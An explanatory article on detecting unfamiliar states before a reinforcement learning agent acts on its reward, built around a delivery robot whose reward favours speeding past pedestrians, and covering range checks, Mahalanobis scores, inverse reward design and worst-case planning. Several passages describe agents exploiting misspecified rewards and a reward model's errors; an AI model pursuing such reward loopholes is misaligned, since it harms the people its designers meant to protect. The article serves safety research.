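# Detecting unfamiliar states before a reinforcement learning agent acts on its reward

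## Rewards, features and what a novelty detector does

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Its designers write the reward, or train a model of it on human judgements, with certain situations in mind, but the program encounters others once it is in use. Novelty detection, also known as out-of-distribution detection, is the attempt to notice when that happens. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) defines it as identifying situations that the program never encountered in training, so that it can fall back on something safer, such as parking an autonomous car at the side of the road. Most of this work is about whether the program is still competent in the new situation. The same tools can also be used to detect when the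 reward may no longer make sense, which can happen even if the program is as competent as ever.

### The agent, its loop and its reward

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the two take turns in a fixed order. The agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, and selects an action using its policy, a rule that maps states to actions. The environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state. Each round is a transition, and a series of transitions up to some end point is an episode. A robot's episode may end when it reaches the goal or falls over.

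Real robots rarely observe the whole state. In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) train a robot that perceives people only through a laser scanner at ankle height, which misses the shoe sticking out 20 to 30 centimetres in front of the ankle. Any check for unfamiliar states on such a robot has to use these incomplete readings.

The reward function turns a state, or a state and an action, into a number. In the standard account (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), the agent seeks the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Future rewards usually count for less, so the sum takes the form r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

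Designers rarely define a reward directly on raw sensor data. Instead, they combine features, which are measured quantities such as speed or the distance to the nearest person. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses the simplest combination, a weighted sum. It distinguishes the designed reward, which the agent optimises, from the true reward, which would express what the designer wants.

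Robots that move among people provide many examples. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) compares over 100 reinforcement learning systems for such robots, and describes keeping a suitable distance from people as one of the social norms. At every step, the reward used by Vaglio and colleagues combines small terms for progress towards the goal and for speed with small penalties for time and for coming within half a metre of a pedestrian. It also includes large one-off amounts, such as a penalty of 50 for driving into somebody who was visible ahead.

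### A delivery robot on unfamiliar ground

Take a delivery robot with a much cruder designed reward, built on two features: its speed *v* in metres per second and the distance *d* in metres to the nearest person. Ten times a second it collects

R = v − 2 × max(0, 1 − d)

so it gains by moving and loses whenever somebody is less than a metre away. The firm trains it at a single depot. In the yard it drives at up to 2 m/s, and nobody comes nearer than 4 metres. Indoors people pass as close as half a metre, and a limiter holds the robot to 0.5 m/s. The reward works well at the depot. Squeezing past a person at half a metre yields −0.5 a step and swinging out to a full metre yields 0.5, so the robot learns to give people room. Then the firm sends it into town and takes the limiter off.

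| Situation | Speed v | Distance d | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot yard, full speed | 2 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Depot indoors, passing at a metre | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Depot indoors, squeezing past | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Town, running down a steep street | 4 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Town, full speed past a pedestrian | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Town, full speed at a sleeping dog | 2 | 6 | 2.0 |

On the steep street, one feature, speed, is outside its training range, which is marginal novelty. The designer did not consider 4 m/s. At that speed, the robot's braking distance is about four times what it was at 2 m/s, and the reward is twice as high.

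The pedestrian is a subtler case. The robot has driven at 2 m/s in the yard and has been half a metre from people indoors, but it has never done both at once. This is joint novelty. The reward for doing both is 1.0, double what the robot collected for its most considerate pass at the depot. The reward favours the fast pass even more when added up over time. Along two metres of pavement beside the pedestrian, the speed term totals 20 at any speed, while the closeness penalty totals 40 at the old indoor speed and only 10 at full speed, because the robot spends fewer steps there. The firm had no reason to think of this combination at the depot, but a designer who does can penalise it. Vaglio and colleagues make their closeness penalty grow with speed and add a term that rewards the robot for stopping when a pedestrian is close in front of it.

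The designed reward doesn't measure dogs, and both features have ordinary yard values, so the reward is the same as for an empty yard. More elaborate rewards can have the same gap. The reward in *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) has a discomfort distance and a penalty factor for each listed type of entity, so an entity of any other type adds nothing to the sum. If the perception system instead assigns the unknown thing to one of its known classes, the reward can take almost any value, as happens with the unforeseen lava in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Lavaland.

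The reward function returns a number in all three town situations. It assigns a number to every input it can accept, and none of those numbers means that nobody considered the input. Rewards written as a list of cases usually cover the remaining inputs with a default value. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) uses a base reward of −0.5 for hitting a person, −0.05 for hitting an obstacle, a small penalty for crowding someone, 1 for reaching the goal, and 0 otherwise. Because 0 is higher than every penalty, a hazard missing from the list scores better than bumping into a wall. A reward model learned from human judgements also returns a number for any input it receives.

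Maximising the reward gives no warning that a state is unfamiliar. The agent compares sums of rewards and picks the largest, and a sum doesn't show how much thought or data went into each term. The 4.0 from the steep street is added in the same way as the 2.0 from the yard, and the agent prefers it because it is larger. If the robot keeps learning in town, it will learn to look for steep streets. If the firm freezes the policy after training, as Vaglio and colleagues did before putting theirs on a real robot, the robot need not compute a reward while it drives, and it keeps the behaviour that the reward produced at the depot. In both cases, a separate program has to give the warning.

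### Reference set, novelty score and threshold

A novelty detector needs a reference set of states that count as familiar. It gives each new state or transition a novelty score, which is higher the less familiar the case is, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

For the delivery robot, the reference set could be every pair of speed and distance in the depot's logs. The score could be the distance from a new pair to the nearest logged pair, ignoring for now that speed and distance have different units. With a threshold of 0.3, the steep street and the pedestrian both raise an alarm. The street scores 2.0, since the closest logged speed is 2 m/s, and the pedestrian scores 1.5, since the closest logged pair is the slow indoor squeeze. The dog scores 0 and raises no alarm, because the detector uses the same two features as the reward and so cannot distinguish this state from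 a logged one either.

*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), which describes a monitor for robot policies, defines the score as a function of everything observed and done so far. The detection time is the first moment the score exceeds the threshold δ, or infinity if it never does. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests eight detectors in a similar way. It fits each one on 30 undisturbed runs of a simulated lunar lander, computes one score per step, and sets the threshold at a high percentile of the scores on undisturbed data or, for one detector, at the maximum. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) keeps only a summary of the training data and compares each episode with it using just two statistics. It reports accuracy equal to or better than that of much heavier detectors.

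### Counting alarms

Suppose the firm goes through 1,100 logged steps by hand, marks 100 of them as truly unfamiliar, and tries its detector with two thresholds.

| | Steps | Alarms, high threshold | Alarms, low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1,000 | 20 | 150 |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 80 | 95 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar cases that raise an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of unfamiliar cases that do. With the high threshold, the false-alarm rate is 2% and the detection rate is 80%. Lowering the threshold raises both, here to 15% and 95%. To compare detectors, researchers often report the false-alarm rate at a 95% detection rate, called FPR at 95% TPR (false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate). For this detector it is 15%.

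AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It is the fraction of pairs, each made of one unfamiliar step and one familiar step, in which the unfamiliar step has the higher score. The 100 unfamiliar steps and the 1,000 familiar ones form 100,000 pairs, so if the unfamiliar step scores higher in 95,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

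To interpret a false-alarm rate, one needs to know whether it is counted per step or per episode. At 2% per step, a 500-step episode, the longest that Vaglio and colleagues allow in training, contains ten false alarms on average. *Progress Probes* defines its false-positive rate per episode, as the share of successful runs in which the monitor fires at any point before the time limit. Neither rate depends on how common unfamiliar steps are in use, although that affects what share of the alarms are genuine.

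A good AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm either. Mittag and colleagues disturbed their lunar lander with nine kinds of fault, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and altered physics. The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, was an ensemble of learned models that predict the next state. With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps, it also fired on 38% of the undisturbed ones, the lowest rate among the eight detectors. With its threshold set to the highest score from undisturbed data, it took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, counting runs without an alarm as 334 steps. These results come from one game and one policy, with faults in sensors, controls and physics, so they do not show how well any of the detectors would catch a state for which the reward is wrong.

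### The moment for a check

Most novelty detectors fall into four families, which differ mainly in how they score a state. Range checks record the lowest and highest value of each feature in the reference set and raise an alarm when a new value falls outside that range. Density and distance models score a state by how sparse the reference set is around it. Disagreement methods train several models on the same data and use the spread of their predictions as the score. Surprise methods predict what will happen next and use the difference between the prediction and what happens as the score. The safety wrapper in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is similar to a surprise method in that it compares observed behaviour with learned behaviour while the system runs.

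A novelty detector can prevent an action only if it finishes after the policy proposes the action and before the motors carry it out. Range checks on the current features can run in that interval, as can density and distance scores for the current state, alone or with the proposed action. So can disagreement between models, because Mittag and colleagues' formula for it uses only the models' predictions of the next state. Their formula for prediction error needs the actual next state, so the robot can compute it only after acting, and can at best use it to stop the following action. The same limit applies to density and distance scores for whole transitions. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) proposes a detector that also has this limit. It compares how likely a transition is forwards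 and backwards, and uses no information from later steps. Including the action gave a small but consistent gain in AUROC over a version that used states alone, and a shorter detection delay.

Even an early check of the current state may not be enough. A delivery robot passing a pedestrian at 0.5 m/s is in a state familiar from the depot, and the problem is its proposal to speed up. To catch this, the detector must score the action together with the state, or predict the state the action leads to and score that. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. It uses the proposed action to forecast an internal representation of the coming situation and estimates the risk of failure from it. However, its monitor learns from both failed and successful runs, and a firm has no failed runs from situations nobody foresaw.

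The check also has to be fast. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots that act on images and instructions, warns that the time a diagnosis takes may cause the collision it should prevent. It cites one novelty signal that arrives in under 100 milliseconds, and large supervising models that produce about one verdict a second. At 2 m/s, the delivery robot travels less than 20 centimetres before the novelty signal arrives, but about two metres before a supervising model gives its verdict.

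## Unfamiliar compared with what: the situations the designer had in mind

So far the delivery robot's reference set has been the depot's logs. But a firm that builds a robot has several collections of familiar situations, gathered at different times and for different purposes, and a state can appear in one but not another.

### Four collections of familiar states

A state can be unfamiliar compared with any of four sets. The first is the states the policy trained in, where the robot has practised. The second is the states people used to learn or test the reward, where someone has compared its values with human judgement. If the engineers also have a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action, the third is the transitions they fitted it to, where data support its predictions. The fourth is the situations the designer thought about while writing the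 reward, some of which may never have occurred.

Suppose the delivery robot trained at the depot day and night, but staff checked its reward only on daytime runs and on a few simulated scenes with a wheelchair user. The engineers fitted the dynamics model to all the depot's logs and to test runs down a ramp at 4 m/s. While writing the closeness penalty, the designer imagined a child running out into the yard, though this never happened.

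| Situation | Policy training | Reward tests | Dynamics data | Designer's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift reversing on the night shift | familiar | new | familiar | new |
| Wheelchair user in a doorway | new | familiar | new | familiar |
| Running downhill at 4 m/s | new | new | familiar | new |
| Child running out into the yard | new | new | new | familiar |

A detector that compares new states with the policy's training states does not flag the forklift, although nobody considered how the reward should treat one. It does flag the wheelchair user, although staff have found that the reward is right in that case. This alarm may still be useful because the robot has never practised the manoeuvre, but it concerns the robot's skill rather than the reward.

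For a question about the reward, the better reference sets are the situations in which the reward was tested and those the designer had in mind. The tests are usually recorded, as are the human judgements used to train a learned reward, but the situations a designer considered when writing a reward by hand usually are not.

Even with a suitable reference set, a mismatch does not show what has changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, name five places where a change can start: the distribution of starting states, the observations, the way the system carries out its policy, the dynamics and the reward mechanism. They point out that the data can also look different when none of these has changed, for instance when the agent has learned to prefer other actions and now visits states that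 its old data barely covered. Under their scheme, sending the delivery robot into town does not change the reward mechanism, because the formula stays the same. The scheme has no category for the formula becoming a worse guide to what the firm wants.

### Changes in the sensors, the physics and the cost

Nasvytis and colleagues draw a coarser distinction. A sensory anomaly, such as dust on the robot's laser scanner, changes what the agent observes but not the environment's dynamics. A semantic anomaly changes the dynamics, so the same action in the same state has different consequences. Ice on the pavement is a semantic anomaly, and the steep street arguably is too. They adapted the terms from supervised learning, where "semantic" refers to the labels on the data. Reinforcement learning data has no labels, so they use "semantic" for changes in the dynamics instead.

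Neither definition mentions the reward. Neither covers the sleeping dog or the pedestrian passed at full speed, because the scanner works and the robot moves as they always have. The experiments do use the reward, to grade noise as light, medium or strong according to whether it lowers the agent's total reward by about 1%, 25% or 50%. This grading makes sense only if the reward is right.

Novelty can also be sorted by the level at which it appears, and *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, AAAI 2021) defines three. A state is a world novelty if it differs by more than a threshold from every state of the world experienced so far, which only an oracle with full access to the world could establish. It is an observation novelty if the difference still shows in what the sensors record. It is an agent novelty if the agent cannot match its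 observation to any of its internal states, or assigns it to a state reserved for novel inputs.

Something can be new at one level but not at another. A world novelty that does not change the observations is called an imperceptible novelty. The dog is one if the robot registers only speed and distance. The framework also uses the term faux novelty for an observation that looks new although the world is not, as when a transmission error garbles the picture of a familiar scene.

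Boult and colleagues use regret, the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action, to decide which novelty matters. Their example is CartPole, a simulation in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent chooses each push by simulating one step ahead with fixed assumptions about gravity, the length of the pole and the strength of its push. When they changed the strength of the push, the agent's predictions got worse the further the true value was from the assumed one, but within reasonable limits it kept the pole up just as well. They call a novelty with almost no regret a managed novelty. A sideways force on the cart did hurt performance. A detector that raised an alarm for every change in the push would be of little use to someone running the cart, because many of the alarms would be for changes that don't affect performance.

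The loss in CartPole is uncontroversial because the pole either falls or it doesn't. The delivery robot's designed reward favours racing past the pedestrian, so if the firm measured regret with that reward, racing past would have zero regret and the situation would count as managed. The firm needs to detect reward-relevant novelty, a difference from the reference set that changes what the right reward would be. The framework comes close to this with nuisance novelty, where the regret in the world and the regret computed from observations differ significantly. But again, only an oracle can compute the regret in the world.

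### The designed reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, a method from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uses the situations the designer had in mind without needing an oracle or a record of the designer's thoughts. Its reference set is the environment for which the designer wrote the reward. The robot treats the designed reward as evidence about the true reward, and works out which true rewards would have led a sensible designer to choose it for that environment.

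The method starts with a prior, a probability for each possible set of true weights. It then needs an observation model, which gives the probability that a designer with certain true weights would write a certain designed reward:

P(designed w | true w) ∝ exp(β × expected true value)

To find the expected true value, the robot works out how it would behave in the design environment if it maximised the designed reward, and scores that behaviour with the true weights. The parameter β measures how good the designer is at choosing a reward. A designer with β = 0 picks at random, and one with a large β almost always picks the best reward available.

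Suppose a lawn lies between the robot and its target in the design environment. One candidate reward sends the robot across the lawn on a six-cell path with four grass cells. Another sends it around the lawn on a ten-cell path with no grass. The designer chooses the second reward. Every cell carries a penalty of 0.1, and the robot considers two equally likely hypotheses: grass adds a penalty of 0.5 per cell, or grass adds none. With β = 2, the designer would choose the second reward with probability 0.96 if grass adds a penalty and 0.31 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the choice raises the probability that grass adds a penalty from 50% to 76%.

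We can also add two equally likely hypotheses about lava, that each cell carries a penalty of 10 or no penalty. The design environment has no lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero on both paths, and the probabilities 0.96 and 0.31 stay the same. The designer's choice therefore gives no information about lava, and the probability that lava is penalized is still 50%. The same is true of any feature absent from the design environment, as long as the prior does not tie its weight to the others.

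In general, with *f* for the feature totals that the designed reward produces in the design environment, the probabilities after seeing the designed reward (the posterior) are

P(true w | designed w) ∝ P(true w) × exp(β w · f) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums the same kind of exponential over every reward the designer could have written. The lawn example had two such rewards, but a realistic case has far too many to sum, and each requires the robot to solve a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore try two approximations. One uses a random sample of possible rewards. The other applies inverse reinforcement learning, a standard technique for inferring a reward from demonstrations, as if a person had demonstrated the behaviour *f* to the robot β times.

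Here the spread of a state's rewards across the posterior serves as the novelty score. It is wide for lava and narrow for grass. It would work less well for the delivery robot. The depot provides evidence about the weights of both the robot's features, speed and closeness, and a weighted sum applies the same weights in town. The fast pass would therefore receive a fairly certain but wrong reward. To be uncertain about that reward, the robot would need a feature for speed near people. The depot's speed limiter would have left that feature's weight almost untested. No feature represents the dog at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the method depends on having such features, and that it cannot be expected to work unless the prior covers a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

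### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass and lava towards a target. The true reward is for reaching the target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The design map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

In two of the four conditions, the robot has an indicator for each kind of terrain. The simpler of the two includes an indicator for lava, which the designer had no reason to use in the reward. In the other, two sensors agree everywhere on the design map but disagree on lava, which one reads as the target and the other as grass. A robot that takes the designed reward literally may head for lava cells if they are closer than the real target, while a robot using inverse reward design goes to a target on which both sensors agree.

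The other two conditions have no lava indicator. Each cell yields 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depends on its terrain. The designer forgets that lava might exist and intends rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observation condition, the experimenters sampled 1,000 examples of those three terrains and fitted a linear formula from the 50 numbers to the reward. In the classifier condition, a program first assigns each cell to one of the three known terrains, and the reward depends only on that label.

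A robot that combined inverse reward design with cautious planning touched lava in a substantially smaller share of runs than one that took the designed reward literally. This was also true when the robot received raw observations with no lava indicator. Many linear formulas over 50 numbers lead to the same behaviour on dirt and grass, and some of them penalise lava heavily. The design map gives no reason to prefer one formula to another, so the reward of a lava cell remains uncertain.

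Every method did worse with classifier features, which made lava harder to detect. A classifier that knows only three terrains must label lava as one of them, and with several lava cells there is a fair chance that it labels at least one as the target. Classifier features also make the inference harder. The designed reward is no longer a linear function of the 50 numbers, so the robot has to find a linear formula that reproduces the behaviour and estimate its uncertainty about that formula at the same time. With raw observations the designed reward is already linear, so finding the formula is easy.

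The outcome measure counts only contact with lava, and a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Uncertainty about the reward doesn't change an agent's behaviour if it maximises expected reward, because averaging a weighted sum over the posterior gives the same result as using the average weights. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in a grid world where the agent is nearly certain of every reward except one tile's. Its belief about that reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. When the agent plans with the mean, it values the route through the tile at 8.0 and the route around it at 5.2, so it goes through. When it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of the route through the tile drops to 2.7, and it goes around.

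Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a worst case instead. They draw several samples of the reward weights from the posterior and look for the path with the best reward under the least favourable sample. The robot can choose that sample once for the whole path or separately at each step. Suppose one sample gives lava −5 and ice 3, and another gives lava 3 and ice −5. A path over one cell of each scores −2 under both samples, so its worst case is −2 if the robot chooses once. If it chooses at each step, the worst case is −5 on the lava and −5 on the ice, or −10 in all. In a preliminary comparison, choosing at each step was substantially more robust. They suggest this is because a small number of samples may include none that is bad for both lava and ice, and the step-by-step method doesn't need one.

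A robot that plans for the worst case can choose differently depending on where the features have their zero. Suppose action A earns 3 under one sample and −1 under another, while action B earns 1 and 0. If the features are shifted so that B scores zero under both samples, A scores 2 and −1, and the robot chooses B because A's worst case is −1. If they are shifted so that A scores zero under both, B scores −2 and 1, and the robot chooses A. A robot that maximises expected reward chooses A every time. The zero of a feature is usually arbitrary, so the designer has to pick a point of comparison on purpose.

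Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three baselines for comparing the sampled reward functions. If the starting state scores zero under every sample, the robot tends to stay where it is when the samples disagree, which is fine in a yard but dangerous on a level crossing. If the average feature totals from the design map score zero, the robot tries to behave as it did there. The third baseline compares each path with all the other available paths. The design-map average worked best, which they attributed to the similarity between the design and test maps, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

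They acknowledge that the cautious robot avoids unexpected good things, including "a giant pot of gold", as well as bad ones. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, describes the same weakness as blindness to success. A planner that penalises uncertainty heavily may ignore its goal and stay among states it considers safe. With an extreme penalty, it could even prefer a harmful action if it was certain of that action's reward.

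### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to solve this problem. Some later work only collects more evidence of the same type. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines them as independent evidence about one true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) asks the designer to compare several possible rewards in a single environment, choosing the questions it expects to be most informative. Neither method can teach the robot about a feature that is missing from the environments the method uses.

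Liampas extends the questions to environments the robot meets in use. The robot stores these until it has a batch, then asks the designer which of a few rewards gives the best behaviour in each. It updates its posterior with the answers and carries it over to the next batch. Meanwhile, it plans cautiously, either by assuming the worst-case reward at each step or by subtracting the variance of the reward from its average.

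Liampas tested the robot on six batches of five 12-by-12 grids, with two questions per batch. To imitate unforeseen features, some features were held at zero until a later batch. The robot updated once for each answer in each grid. It reached optimal performance after about 40 updates, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. Cautious planning nearly halved the variance of the reward while the robot was still very uncertain.

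These results are weaker evidence about unknown features than they first appear. Each batch accounts for ten updates, so the robot was already performing optimally after the fourth batch, before the last two batches had introduced their features. The most likely reason is that the method searches for the true reward in a fixed set of candidates, so identifying it from the early features also determines its weights on the late ones. A real designer's wishes don't come from a set the robot already has. The unforeseen features were also in the robot's feature list from the beginning, like the lava indicator in the easier versions of Lavaland. And the answers came from a program that knew the true reward, whereas a person would have to judge rewards without that knowledge, separately for every grid.

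A robot can also ask the designer about unfamiliar situations before it goes into use. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a robot that searches a large collection of development environments for the one that would reveal most about the true reward. The designer then revises the reward to work there. In a simplified driving task, where a car had to merge into the leftmost lane, this method improved behaviour in held-out environments faster than the alternatives and tended to find cases where the current reward failed. The designer considers more situations this way, but only ones in the collection, so the firm would find out about the dog only if its simulator could produce one. He and Dragan note that if the environments in use are drastically different, the robot remains exposed to failures nobody anticipated.

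An agent doesn't need to ask about every unfamiliar state. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two ways of choosing where to ask for a demonstration. The first chooses the states that reveal most about the reward, so it may ask about the exact reward of a state that the agent already knows to avoid. The second aims at a good policy and skips such questions, because the answers would not change what the agent does.

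### Doing without the design environment

All of this relies on knowing which environment the designer had in mind. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that, given the true reward, the designed reward is statistically independent of the environment in which the agent acts. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises such a fixed reward over outcomes ends in catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. The proof does not directly cover an agent that treats the designed reward as evidence, because the agent in the paper takes that reward literally. But it suggests that if the true reward is much richer than anything a designer can write down, most of its weights will stay as uncertain as the lava's, and a worst-case planner will find very few actions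 acceptable.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), one of two proposals from that year that use other reference sets, covers language models that generate several answers and keep the one a reward model scores highest. It trains a small network to reproduce the output of a fixed network on familiar data. If the small network makes a large error on a new answer, the method treats that answer's score with caution. The method needs a collection of familiar data but no model of the designer, and in the reported experiments it reduced exploitation of errors in the reward.

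Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, judge novelty against the agent's entire history. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a large negative reward, −L, is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain and much to lose from anything unprecedented. When the value it expects drops to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, such as a human operator. They measure novelty by the length of the shortest program that could read through the history and stop at exactly the present moment, with a shorter program meaning greater novelty. They prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, and that no sufficiently simple kind of event happens for the first time through the agent's own optimising.

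The proof concerns an idealised agent that no computer can run exactly. The protection also depends on the mentors, because anything a mentor has done becomes part of the history, and the agent may then repeat it even if the reward rates it incorrectly.

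## Range checks, and why they miss new combinations of familiar values

The simplest range check uses the lowest and highest values of each feature in the reference set as its limits. At the depot, the delivery robot's speed ranges from 0 to 2 m/s, so reaching 4 m/s on the steep street raises an alarm.

One bad reading can make such limits too wide. If the speed sensor once wrongly read 9 m/s at the depot, the upper limit becomes 9 and the check no longer flags the steep street. Engineers can instead use percentiles, such as the 0.5th and the 99.5th, which a few extreme readings barely change, but then about 1% of familiar values of each feature raise an alarm.

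The check needs two comparisons per feature. The alarm shows which feature exceeded which limit, so a technician can see at once that, for example, the robot was moving at 4 m/s when the limit was 2 m/s. A value beyond the limit always raises an alarm, even when the other features are ordinary.

### Why separate checks cannot react to a new combination

Together, the range checks accept every state inside a box. For the delivery robot, the box is a rectangle covering speeds from 0 to 2 m/s and distances of half a metre or more. Passing a pedestrian at 2 m/s from half a metre away is one corner of that rectangle, so the checks don't flag it.

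Range checks test each feature separately, however many features there are. Whether the speed check fires depends only on the speed, so how often it fires depends only on the distribution of speeds, which statisticians call the marginal distribution of speed. If a change alters which values occur together but leaves every marginal distribution intact, each check fires exactly as often as before. With minimum and maximum limits, no familiar value raises an alarm, so no combination of familiar values does either. With percentile limits, the share of steps with at least one alarm can shift a little, because alarms on different features may coincide more or less often.

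To notice the change, a detector has to use the way features vary together. The classical measure is the Mahalanobis distance, here squared:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of feature values, μ is their average over the reference set, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which contains the spread of each feature and how strongly each pair varies together. Mittag and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ to handle cases where the data determine it poorly. The formula measures each deviation relative to the feature's spread, so the different units of speed and distance don't affect the result.

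For two standardised features, meaning that the engineers have subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

where a and b are the two values and ρ is their correlation. At the depot the robot drives fast when people are far away and slowly when they are near. Suppose that speed and distance have a correlation of 0.95 there, and that the robot passes the pedestrian with its speed 1.5 standard deviations above average and its distance 1.5 below. Neither value is unusual. If the features follow a bell curve, 13% of familiar values lie at least that far from the average.

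| State | Speed | Distance | Calculation | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, nobody near | +1.5 | +1.5 | (2.25 − 4.275 + 2.25) / 0.0975 | 2.3 |
| Fast, pedestrian near | +1.5 | −1.5 | (2.25 + 4.275 + 2.25) / 0.0975 | 90 |

If the two features were uncorrelated, both states would score 4.5. With a correlation of 0.95 and bell-shaped data, about a third of familiar states score above 2.3 and only 1% score above 9.2, so the fast pass scores far above any sensible threshold. The formula suits familiar states that form a single, roughly elliptical cloud, and the states in a real depot with a yard and corridors might not form one.

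A reward can still be right for a new combination of familiar values. The delivery robot's designed reward adds one term for speed and one for distance. If the true reward had the same form, and each term were right over its familiar range, the designed reward would be right for every combination of familiar values, and the firm would need only range checks. But speed matters more near people, so the true reward doesn't have that form. A reward that adds up features separately and a detector that checks them separately both rely on the features not interacting, and they go wrong in the same states.

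### How many combinations a log can hold

Ten features with five possible values each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. A robot that records ten steps a second logs a million steps in about 28 hours. Those steps could cover at most about a tenth of the combinations, and in practice would cover far fewer because successive steps are nearly the same.

Range checks have a similar problem with continuous features. Suppose the familiar states fill a ball and the checks accept everything in the smallest box around it. The ball takes up 79% of the box when there are two features but only 0.25% when there are ten, so with ten features nearly all of the box contains nothing familiar.

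More driving at the depot would not fill these gaps. Duan, He and colleagues (2025), in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, study jointly novel states, which they call out-of-combination states. In one of their examples, a car must avoid a tree and wait for a pedestrian at the same time, having met each only separately. They argue that neither a more exploratory policy nor more data can reach such states if the training environment never produces them. At the depot, the indoor speed limiter rules out fast passes in the same way.

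They also found that, in a simulated roundabout, an agent trained on logged data with CQL, a standard method, predicted similar future rewards for familiar and new combinations of vehicles, although its predictions for the new ones were unreliable. The predicted rewards therefore can't be used to detect new combinations. A policy that imitated successful runs with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, handled new combinations better than the standard methods. This improves competence, but a robot that can handle fast passes will still make them if the reward favours them.

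*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of combinatorial generalization, and distinguishes new combinations of objects' features from changes in how the objects relate to each other. A robot may be familiar with a dog and its owner but never have encountered a lead stretched between them. As with the sleeping dog, no detector will react to the lead if no feature describes it.

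### Fifty checks at once

Adding features also increases false alarms. If each of fifty checks fires on 1% of familiar states, independently of the others, about 39% of familiar states (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) raise at least one alarm. Real features are rarely independent, so the share could be anywhere from 1%, if the checks always fire together, to 50%, if no two ever do.

The firm can cut the false alarm rate for each feature to 0.02%, which keeps the total at 1% or less however the features are related. For bell-shaped features, this widens the limits from 2.6 to 3.7 standard deviations, so the checks miss more unfamiliar states.

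Even these wide limits catch some states that a joint score misses. Suppose one of fifty uncorrelated features is 4 standard deviations from its average while the rest are ordinary. The range check raises an alarm. The squared Mahalanobis distance here is the sum of the fifty squared deviations, which averages 50 over familiar states. The unusual feature contributes 16 instead of about 1, so the total is around 65, below the threshold of 76 needed for a 1% false-alarm rate. It makes sense to run both checks, and the joint score takes little time to compute. Mittag and colleagues measured a median of 0.037 microseconds to compute a Mahalanobis score for one transition.

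### Checking pairs and triples

A detector can also check small groups of features. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers try out combinations of settings, and Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, apply it to training data. A *t*-way value combination is a set of *t* features with a value for each. For a drone, a ground speed of 5 metres per second in a certain region would be a two-way combination. The *t*-way coverage of a data set is the share of all valid *t*-way combinations that occur in it. To compare new data with a reference set, they use

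(number of *t*-way combinations in the new data that the reference set lacks) / (number of *t*-way combinations in the new data)

which is 0 if nothing is new and 1 if everything is. Applied to a single state, it can serve as a novelty score.

Pairs are far easier to cover than whole states. Ten features with five values each have 1,125 possible pairs of values and 15,000 triples, but nearly ten million full combinations. Cody and colleagues also cite evidence from software testing that interactions among a limited number of components cause nearly all failures, but there is no comparable evidence for reward functions.

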